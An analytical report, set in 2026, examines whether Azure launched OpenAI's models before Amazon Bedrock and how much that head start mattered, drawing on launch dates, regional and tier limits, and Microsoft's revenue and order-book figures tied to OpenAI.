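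Sources conflict on whether Azure had GPT-5.6 before Amazon Bedrock. Microsoft made all three GPT-5.6 models generally available on 9 July, the day OpenAI released them. AWS's Bedrock documentation page *GPT-5.6 Sol* gives 13 July as the launch date. But Amazon's running log of OpenAI news dates the Bedrock launch to 9 July, which would mean Azure had no lead.

The later date is more likely to be right. Classmethod's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol / Terra / Luna Are Now Supported* (2026), a hands-on test published by the Japanese cloud consultancy on 14 July, also gives 13 July as the date of general availability on Bedrock. Amazon may have used the date of OpenAI's own release for its entry.

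For the next two launches, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Azure was ahead of Bedrock by at most about 40 days and may not have led at all. *GPT-6 Astra, Sol, and Luna for production AI agents in Microsoft Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2026) announced both models on Azure on 22 September. They were on Bedrock by about 1 November, when *Amazon Bedrock adds cross-Region OpenAI model access for Canadian organizations* (AiSeek, 2026) summarised an AWS post that listed them. AWS could have launched them at any time before that, including on the same day as Azure or earlier.

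The AWS list also included GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI described as close to Astra in ability at a fifth of the price. There is no firm Azure date for Sol to compare, and only an approximate one for the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra. In its *model catalog*, a collection of Foundry posts, Microsoft announced Terra's general availability about a week after announcing a service that had reached Foundry on 22 October. Terra was missing from the AWS list, which could mean Azure had it first, but the list covered only models that customers could reach from Canada.

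OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in its own products and its API at the same time on 17 November, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* (Riley, 2026) reported the release the same day. By 05:10 UTC on 18 November, *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), from the price tracker ModelIndex.ai, listed Astra on both Azure and Bedrock with 100 percent uptime, which suggests that both were already answering requests.

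A price tracker that collects its data from other aggregators is weaker evidence than a dated announcement from Microsoft or AWS, and it can't show which cloud offered the model first that day. Still, its data are hard to reconcile with another four-day wait.

### When GPT-6 Astra opened to all Azure customers

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, in stages. On 3 September it gave the model to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and promised it to API developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's launch post said both Azure and Bedrock would get Astra in the second stage, and InfoQ (2026) reported the same plan. The announcement gave businesses no reason to expect Azure to get the model much sooner than Bedrock.

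Microsoft also started offering GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, but only through its Foundry Limited Access Program. *GPT-6 Astra in Microsoft Foundry*, a futurework.blog post written the next day by an Azure user, describes looking for Astra in Foundry right after the announcement and being unable to get it. The post says "most of us are waiting".

Microsoft seems to have made the model generally available later on 4 September. Sweetman and Moneypenny's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) had announced the limited release on the Azure blog. When Microsoft edited the post at 21:53 UTC that day, its web address contained "now-generally-available", and its picture's file name referred to general availability for all customers. The text of a later version, Microsoft's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), edited on 14 September, confirms that the model was open to everyone but does not give the date it opened.

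AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) is dated 8 September. Azure's lead therefore depends on which Azure date one uses:

- **Five days**, counting from the first selected Azure customers on 3 September. This compares a limited preview on one cloud with general availability on the other.
- **Four days**, counting from 4 September, when all Azure customers probably got access. This is the fairest comparison.
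- **Minus six days**, if Microsoft did not open Astra to everyone until 14 September. AWS would then have been first. The edit of 4 September makes this unlikely.

OpenAI met the clause on 3 September if a limited preview counts as shipping, regardless of what happened afterwards. If only general availability counts, a web address and a file name are the evidence that OpenAI met it by four days.

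### Whether the contract or engineering held AWS back

A four-day gap could mean that AWS was ready but the contract required it to wait, or that AWS needed four more days to get the model running. The companies have not published a minimum head start, so the only way to tell is from the pattern of dates.

If a fixed waiting period caused the gap between the Azure and AWS launches, the gap should be about the same for large and small models. AWS should also launch with a finished service, since its engineers would have had extra time. And if Azure launched a model late, AWS would have to launch it late too.

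Engineering delays, by contrast, should be longest for the first models, when the work is new, and shrink with practice. They should also vary from model to model, and AWS might launch a basic version first and complete it later.

AWS's launch record fits engineering delays better than a wait for permission. AWS took 34 days to move GPT-5.5 from preview to general availability. It launched GPT-5.6 four days after OpenAI did, and GPT-6.2 Astra within about a day. According to Classmethod, AWS's first version of GPT-5.6 ran only in US regions and accepted less text per request than the later version. Five weeks later, *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (AWS, 2026) announced that AWS could route requests across regions and that the models now worked with more of its interfaces. If AWS had finished its work and was only waiting for permission, it would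 probably have had less left to add.

The launch dates are some evidence of a waiting period. Microsoft launched GPT-5.6 on a Thursday and AWS followed on Monday. Microsoft also began offering Astra on a Thursday, and AWS followed on the Tuesday after the Labor Day weekend. Both gaps are two working days, which a two-working-day rule would explain. But companies rarely launch business products at weekends, and two matches are weak evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra does not fit the rule unless the rule exempts updates to an existing model or Microsoft waived it.

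Another possibility is that the contract requires only that Azure launch first, with no minimum gap. AWS could then launch an hour later, and any longer delay would be caused by AWS rather than the contract. All the main launches since the amendment are consistent with such a rule, though GPT-6.2 Astra is consistent only if it launched on Azure earlier that day than on AWS.

Azure may also have been ahead because OpenAI delivered models to Microsoft earlier than to AWS. Launch dates can't show whether it did, and neither cloud company has said when OpenAI delivers new models. If Microsoft got each model a month before launch and AWS got it a week before, AWS would finish second even if its engineers worked as fast as they could. The fall in Azure's lead to about a day in November could then mean that OpenAI had begun delivering models to AWS earlier.

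A late launch on Azure would be the best test of the rule. If Microsoft had trouble with a new model and AWS held back a finished version until Azure was ready, that would be good evidence that the rule is binding. If AWS went ahead, either the rule would be weak or the exception would apply. No main model has tested this, because Azure offered GPT-5.6 and at least limited access to GPT-6 Astra on the day OpenAI released them. The closest cases are the government versions of Terra and Luna, which AWS launched first.

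### Google Cloud and Oracle

Google Cloud opened an invite-only preview of OpenAI's models on 21 October and barred customers from using it in production. That was 177 days after the amendment allowed OpenAI to sell there. By then Azure customers had been able to use GPT-5.6 for 104 days and GPT-6 Astra for almost seven weeks.

A general head start for Azure can't explain a delay that long, since AWS was selling the same models months earlier under the same clause. Amazon had made its deal with OpenAI in February, so its engineers had a reason to start early. For Google's customers, the time it took to reach and carry out a deal with OpenAI mattered far more than the order of launches.

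The preview raises no problem under the clause, because Azure was ahead under any definition of a launch. It still shows why the definition matters, since a retailer on Google Cloud could have used the preview to test whether an OpenAI model writes good product descriptions, but would have needed another service to use those descriptions in its shop.

OpenAI also sells through Oracle, which could either host the models itself or take orders and pass the requests on to OpenAI. Under the sales reading of the clause, Oracle competes with Azure in both cases, but under the hosting reading it does so only if it hosts the models. There are no firm launch dates for individual models on Oracle to compare with Azure's, so Oracle is left out of the head start calculation.

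### Where the Azure and AWS versions differed

Two clouds can sell the same model with different limits, three of which matter most to business customers. The context window is the amount of text the model can process in one request. The available regions determine where the cloud company can process a customer's data. The service tier determines whether the customer can pay for faster answers or reserved capacity.

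| Model and date | Azure | Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 at launch, July | 28 regions, with an option to keep processing in Asia-Pacific; faster and reserved tiers | US regions only; 272,000-token context window |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, later | No later comparison available | 1,050,000-token context window; access from many more regions, with no option to keep processing in Europe or Asia; standard tier only |
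| GPT-6 Astra, September | Worldwide or US processing; standard tier at first, reserved capacity by 14 September | Up to 1 million input tokens |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 18 November | 1,050,000-token context window; worldwide, US or EU processing | 1,050,000-token context window; worldwide or US processing |

The difference in context length for GPT-5.6 may be smaller than it looks. An earlier version of AWS's model page listed the limit as 272,000 tokens, roughly 200,000 English words. Microsoft labelled its launch prices "short context", the label AWS later used for requests of up to 272,000 tokens, so it is unclear whether Azure accepted longer requests from the start. A law firm searching a large case file might have needed to split it into parts to stay under the limit, which would not have affected an insurer summarising one claim at a time.

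The gap was larger for customers outside the United States. Those who could let AWS process requests anywhere in the world had to wait until 17 August for cross-region routing, 39 days after GPT-5.6 arrived on Azure. Those who needed processing to stay in Asia or Europe had to wait longer. In the later version of the model page, AWS offered customers in Seoul and Frankfurt only its "Global" option, which can send requests anywhere in the world.

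Viva Republica, the South Korean company behind the finance app Toss, is such a customer. Its head of data and AI said in Microsoft's GPT-5.6 announcement that Azure's Asia-Pacific option allowed the company to keep data processing "regionally anchored". Microsoft chose the quotation for publicity, but companies do need such an option when regulators or contracts restrict where their data may go. Azure's advantage with these customers does not depend on a four-day lead and would remain even if AWS launched every model first.

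Azure's advantage in regional processing varied by model. Azure offered no European processing for GPT-6 Astra at launch, as futurework.blog pointed out. GPT-6.1 Terra had European and Asia-Pacific options from the first day. For GPT-6.2 Astra, ModelIndex listed a European option on Azure but none on Bedrock.

Microsoft also charges 20 percent more to process GPT-6.2 Astra in the EU than to let Azure process it anywhere. Both Azure and AWS add 10 percent to keep processing in the United States. By contrast, Microsoft does not seem to have charged extra for having a model first. Its published prices for GPT-6 Astra were the same on 3 September, when AWS did not have the model, and on 14 September, when AWS had it. Charging more would have been hard, because customers could expect to buy the model directly from OpenAI within days.

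Azure also had an advantage in service tiers in July. Its customers could pay for priority processing or reserve capacity for GPT-5.6 from the first day, while AWS still offered neither for Sol when it published the later model page. A company running a customer hotline might care more about these options than about getting the model a few days earlier. By November, OpenAI had the advantage. ModelIndex listed two faster tiers for GPT-6.2 Astra that only OpenAI offered, at two and three times the standard price.

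### What a few days are worth to a buyer

The insurer from the earlier example might have a committed-spend contract with AWS and summarise 100,000 claims a day, each with 5,000 tokens of documents and a 500-token summary. At the July price of GPT-5.6 Sol, $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, this would cost $4,000 a day.

When GPT-5.6 comes out on Azure, the insurer has two choices:

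1. It can keep using GPT-5.5 on AWS for four more days. The summaries are slightly worse than they could be, and nothing else changes.
2. It can move the work to Azure for those four days and pay Microsoft $16,000. If it is falling short of its AWS commitment, the whole $16,000 is an extra cost. It also needs a contract with Microsoft, a security review, and a safe way to send medical or financial records from one cloud to the other.

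Few large insurers could complete the second list in four days. AWS would have the model before the insurer had permission to use it on Azure, so the head start would not help this customer. A five-week lead, like the one for GPT-5.5, might leave time to finish the review and use the model, but the insurer would be moving a working system for at most a few weeks of early access.

A company that sells a coding assistant has more reason to hurry, because its users compare it with competing assistants and some may leave if a rival offers the newest model four days earlier.

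But this company can usually go directly to OpenAI. GPT-5.6 came out on OpenAI's service and Azure on the same day, and GPT-6.2 was in OpenAI's API from the start. Moving to AWS afterwards is not difficult, because Bedrock accepts requests written with OpenAI's software library. According to AWS's model page, a developer mainly has to change the web address, access key and model name. The company could therefore start with OpenAI on Thursday and switch to AWS on Monday without opening an Azure account.

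GPT-6 Astra was a partial exception. OpenAI's API did not open to all developers on 3 September, so Microsoft's Limited Access Program may have been one of the few ways to get the model that day. Replit, which makes AI coding software, praised Astra on Foundry in Microsoft's announcement. But Microsoft decided who got early access, so an ordinary customer who opened an Azure account on 3 September to use Astra would have had to wait.

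A four-day lead is of little benefit even to a company that uses a new model from its first hour. GPT-5.6 was OpenAI's newest main model for eight weeks, from 9 July until Astra launched on 3 September, and four days is 7 percent of that time. OpenAI replaced Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra after about eleven weeks, and four days is 5 percent of that.

Azure therefore has the best chance of winning business from companies that already use both it and AWS and cannot buy directly from OpenAI, perhaps because their customers' contracts name only the two cloud providers. These companies have already done the security reviews and signed the contracts, so they can send requests to Azure the day a model launches. They can move back just as easily once AWS offers the model too, and those with unspent AWS commitments have a reason to do so.

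## Whether Microsoft is still OpenAI's main cloud

OpenAI probably still buys more computing power from Microsoft than from anyone else, though Oracle could catch up in 2027 or later. Sales of OpenAI's models are harder to compare, because Microsoft reports combined growth for all the models it sells, and OpenAI gave no figures when it described its growth on Bedrock. The third possible meaning of "primary cloud partner" is the cloud where products launch first, but launch order can't be used to judge Microsoft's position because the Azure-first clause itself puts Azure first.

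### What OpenAI pays Microsoft

Bishop reported that the $10 billion Microsoft earned from OpenAI between July and September 2026 was about 11 percent of Microsoft's total revenue. In the year to 30 June, Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from OpenAI, according to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. That is an average of $6 billion a quarter. OpenAI paid Microsoft about two-thirds more than that in the first full quarter after the April amendment.

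Both totals include OpenAI's revenue share and its computing bills. Axios reported in October that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year. If the reported 20 percent share is right, roughly $2.5 billion of the quarter's $10 billion was revenue share. The other $7.5 billion, a rate of $30 billion a year, was presumably almost all for computing.

### What OpenAI has promised each supplier

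OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Azure has no published schedule, so a yearly rate depends on the end date one assumes:

- If OpenAI spends the money by the end of 2030, when its revenue share payments stop, it has about 5.2 years from the October 2025 agreement and would average $48 billion a year.
- If it has until the end of 2032, when Microsoft's licence expires, it would average $35 billion a year over 7.2 years.

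The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years, starting in 2027. The companies may have changed that contract since.

| Supplier | Total commitment | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $250 billion, on top of earlier commitments | Unpublished | $35 billion to $48 billion |
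| Oracle | $300 billion, as reported in 2025 | About five years from 2027 | $60 billion |
| Amazon | $138 billion, of which OpenAI added $100 billion in February 2026 | Eight years for the added part | $12.5 billion for the added part, or about $17 billion if the whole sum falls in those eight years |

On these averages, Oracle would become OpenAI's largest supplier in 2027. Through the end of 2030, OpenAI would spend almost as much with Oracle as with Microsoft, and AWS would be a distant third. Four years of the Oracle contract would cost $240 billion, and OpenAI would spend $250 billion on Azure if it met the earlier of the two end dates.

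Averages are a rough guide because data centres take years to build, so payments usually start low and rise. For 2026, Microsoft's actual revenue from OpenAI is better evidence. OpenAI's computing bill at Microsoft is about $30 billion a year, well above the annual average of its AWS contract, and its main Oracle contract has not started.

### OpenAI's share of Microsoft's order book

Microsoft's commercial remaining performance obligation is the revenue that business customers have contracted to pay and Microsoft has not yet earned. It rose from $392 billion at the end of September 2025 to $625 billion three months later, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*. OpenAI signed its $250 billion commitment during those three months. VectorShift put OpenAI's share of the total at about 45 percent, or $281 billion, in a summary of the December results.

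Microsoft has since given investors growth rates that can be used to estimate OpenAI's share. On the July earnings call, Hood said the contract total had grown 84 percent in a year, to $678 billion, but only 25 percent without OpenAI (Microsoft, 2026). The total a year earlier was $368 billion. Even if none of that came from OpenAI, 25 percent growth would have brought other customers' contracts to only $460 billion, so OpenAI must have accounted for at least $218 billion in June 2026, about a third of the total.

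The true figure was probably closer to $250 billion. StatementDog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language record of the January call, puts growth in contracts with everyone except OpenAI at 28 percent. That rate implies that OpenAI already accounted for about $29 billion of the order book at the end of 2024. If it accounted for the same amount in June 2025, its contracts made up $254 billion of the order book a year later.

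At $30 billion a year, OpenAI would take seven to nine years to use up contracts of this size. It will have to either buy much more from Azure each year or keep buying into the 2030s.

### Azure's growth since April

Azure's growth sped up after AWS began selling OpenAI's models, which suggests that exclusive access to those models was not the main reason customers needed Azure.

| Quarter | Azure's growth on the year before | Contracted future revenue at the end of the quarter |
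|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 39% | $625 billion |
| January to March 2026 | 40% | $627 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 43% | $678 billion |
| July to September 2026 | 48% | $677 billion |

The last row comes from Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results. In *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*, Bishop (2026) reported that Azure brought in $33.2 billion that quarter, the first quarterly figure Microsoft had published for it. Microsoft expected growth of 49 to 50 percent in the final quarter of 2026, according to *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, AlphaSense's summary of the October call.

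These figures rule out a collapse, but they are weak evidence that customers didn't care about the loss of exclusivity. Azure had more demand than it could serve throughout the period, so its growth depended on how fast Microsoft could add capacity. Hood told investors in July that whenever engineers freed some capacity, Microsoft sold it within the quarter. If some customers had left to use OpenAI's models on Bedrock, others would have taken their place and the growth rate would have looked the same.

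OpenAI's own purchases also raise Azure's growth. The $10 billion from OpenAI would be 30 percent of Azure's revenue if Microsoft counted all of it there. Part of the acceleration may therefore come from OpenAI's spending rather than from other businesses choosing Azure.

### Sales of OpenAI's models through each cloud

The $10 billion is what OpenAI pays Microsoft. It excludes what Azure's customers pay Microsoft for OpenAI's models. The closest public measure of those sales is Microsoft Foundry's revenue. In July, Nadella said Foundry had 100,000 customers and that its revenue had more than doubled in a year. By October it had more than 120,000 customers, and revenue had more than tripled, according to AlphaSense.

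Foundry grew faster after AWS started selling OpenAI's models. But Foundry offers more than 11,000 models, and Microsoft did not break down the revenue by developer, so it is unclear how much of the growth came from OpenAI's models. Revenue from open-source models, for example, had grown tenfold. AlphaSense attributed Foundry's growth to more efficient use of chips, extra capacity for customers and higher revenue per token.

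OpenAI's December statement about its fast growth on Bedrock came without figures, so it is no help in comparing the two clouds.

The October Axios report gives some indication of the size of partner sales. In September, OpenAI's annualised revenue was widely reported as $70 billion. Sources told Axios that this figure had been adjusted upwards by $20 billion to count sales through partners in full.

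The amount each cloud would add to such an adjustment depends on what it pays OpenAI. If Azure and AWS each had $10 billion in sales, counting them in full would add the whole $10 billion for Azure, which pays OpenAI nothing. If Amazon keeps a fifth of what its customers pay, OpenAI already counts the other $8 billion as revenue, so AWS would add only $2 billion. A gap of $20 billion would then point to large sales on Azure, but only if OpenAI included Azure's sales in the higher figure. The report does not establish that it did or divide the $20 billion by partner.

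OpenAI itself may be the main seller of its models, ahead of either cloud. In June 2024, The Information reported that businesses were buying more access to the models from OpenAI directly than from Microsoft. If that is still true, "primary cloud partner" would mean the larger of two resellers, and the available figures do not show which is larger.

### Whether OpenAI's growth has moved to other clouds

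The contracts support the view that Microsoft is still at the centre of OpenAI's business. OpenAI has committed to more than $200 billion of future Azure purchases, and it can't cancel them just because another cloud has a better offer. Its use of Azure has also risen, to $10 billion a quarter.

OpenAI's purchases from Microsoft go well beyond AI chips. In April, Nadella described OpenAI as a large customer for "all the other compute" too, and in July he said it was running work on Cobalt, Microsoft's general-purpose processor. Microsoft's Maia 200 AI chip was running OpenAI's models, and ChatGPT was using Web IQ, a Microsoft service that supplies agents with information from the web. If OpenAI wanted to leave, it would have to replace all of this while its demand was growing.

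Microsoft also owns a stake in OpenAI, so it profits even if OpenAI grows on AWS. By the end of 2025, it had paid $11.7 billion of its $13 billion funding commitment, according to Game Industry Library (2026).

The opposing view is that new business matters more than old contracts. OpenAI's largest recorded new computing commitment since October 2025 is $100 billion to Amazon. Microsoft's order book grew by $51 billion between March and June 2026, but Hood said that all of the growth came from customers other than "frontier model companies", the developers of the most advanced models. The order book then shrank by $1 billion over the summer. On this view, the $10 billion a quarter reflects the delivery of computing that OpenAI ordered when it still needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, and is weak evidence of which provider OpenAI would choose today.

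OpenAI also has a practical reason to look elsewhere, because Microsoft cannot build capacity fast enough for the customers it already has. Some of the computing power Microsoft rents from other companies was late in 2026, and AlphaSense reported that Microsoft expected those contracts to start in the first half of 2027. If Microsoft has to rent chips from other suppliers, OpenAI may as well rent from them directly. OpenAI can also now sell through AWS to customers who would never have moved to Azure.

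The two sides mostly disagree about what the lack of new Azure orders means. At its current rate, OpenAI will take seven to nine years to make the purchases it has already committed to. It has no need to sign for more, so the lack of new orders is weak evidence that it is turning away from Azure. A better test would be OpenAI's yearly payments to each supplier in 2027 and 2028. If Azure's share falls while OpenAI's total spending rises, the growth has moved to other suppliers, even though Microsoft is still collecting tens of billions of dollars.

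For now, Microsoft has a stronger case than Oracle or Amazon to be considered OpenAI's main cloud for computing. Its case is based on payments it has already booked, while much of theirs depends on capacity they have yet to deliver. On sales, the case against Microsoft is plausible, but no figures support it.

### Microsoft's own models and Anthropic's

Microsoft depends on OpenAI too. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reports an estimate that about 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue came from OpenAI. A rough check gives 65 percent, based on the $24.1 billion Microsoft earned from OpenAI in the year to June and the $37 billion a year at which it put its AI business in April. According to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion in unpaid bills at the end of September, up from $6 billion in June.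 That is more than two months of revenue at the latest rate.

Microsoft has responded by building its own models, called MAI, and by using Anthropic's. It designs its Copilot assistants so that the software around the model, which holds the memory and the company's data, works with any of these models. In July, Nadella said this made Microsoft's products more resilient "because every model is substitutable".

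Nadella told investors in April that he would create an Excel spreadsheet with Anthropic's Opus model and check it with OpenAI's Codex. Three months later, he said that a small in-house model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, matched GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at a much lower cost. In Excel, which once used only OpenAI's models, OpenAI could therefore lose the routine work to Microsoft's model and some of the difficult work to Anthropic's.

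AlphaSense reported that Microsoft wants its MAI models to come close to each leading model three to six months after it comes out, while spending far less on training. For any task where a model that far behind is good enough, a four-day head start on OpenAI's newest model has almost no value to Microsoft or its customers.

By the end of 2025, Anthropic had also made a large commitment to buy Azure services, and Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its stake in Anthropic in the quarter to June 2026. The number of Foundry customers building with models from several developers had grown fivefold since the start of that year.

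The exception applies if Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support a product. Microsoft's in-house models make it less likely that it cannot, because they free up AI chips. Microsoft said that one of these models had cut the cost of the chips behind image generation in PowerPoint by up to 84 percent. It can rent the freed chips to Azure customers or use them to launch OpenAI's next model on time.

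As Microsoft sells more of its own AI products, it has more reason not to carry OpenAI's. It is unlikely to refuse ordinary models, because it keeps everything that customers pay for them on Azure, and a gap in Foundry's catalogue would undermine its promise to offer customers a choice of models. The risk is greater for agent products, because OpenAI's Frontier does much the same job as Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents. Companies had registered nearly 40 million agents with Agent 365 by July and more than 50 million by October. If OpenAI offered Microsoft a later version of Frontier to sell, Microsoft would have to decide whether to promote a competitor to its own system. Under the "or" reading of the exception, a refusal would free OpenAI to launch that version elsewhere first.

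### What competition authorities have examined

The CMA's decision on the partnership and the FTC staff report both date from 2025, so neither assesses the April 2026 terms. The amendment ended Microsoft's exclusive hold on API work, one of the limits on OpenAI's freedom that had concerned the CMA. It did little to change Microsoft's influence as a supplier of computing power, since OpenAI could already buy most of its computing elsewhere.

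A promise to launch first on one cloud raises a narrower question than exclusivity does, namely whether rival clouds get the product soon enough to compete. It would be hard to argue that a delay of a few days keeps them from competing.

### How much of this comes from the launch clause

Very little of Microsoft's current position depends on OpenAI launching products first on Azure. Without the clause, Microsoft would still have its stake, its licence, its revenue share and the $250 billion of promised purchases.

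The clause may have helped Foundry, whose revenue more than tripled year over year in the July–September quarter. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra both came out that quarter, and on the most likely dates, Azure had each model four days before AWS. Those eight days out of 92 would not explain much of the increase, even if every customer who wanted the models had to use Azure during that time. Some customers may have stayed with Azure after AWS got the models, but there is no public count of them.

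A growing number of customers have been using Anthropic's models on Azure, even though Anthropic has long-standing partnerships with Amazon and Google. Those customers seem to want a wide choice of models under one contract from Foundry, and they can have that without getting any of the models first.

Microsoft does not appear to have needed the clause's protection against late delivery so far. It would still have earned about $10 billion from OpenAI that quarter if OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 on AWS four days before Azure instead of four days after.
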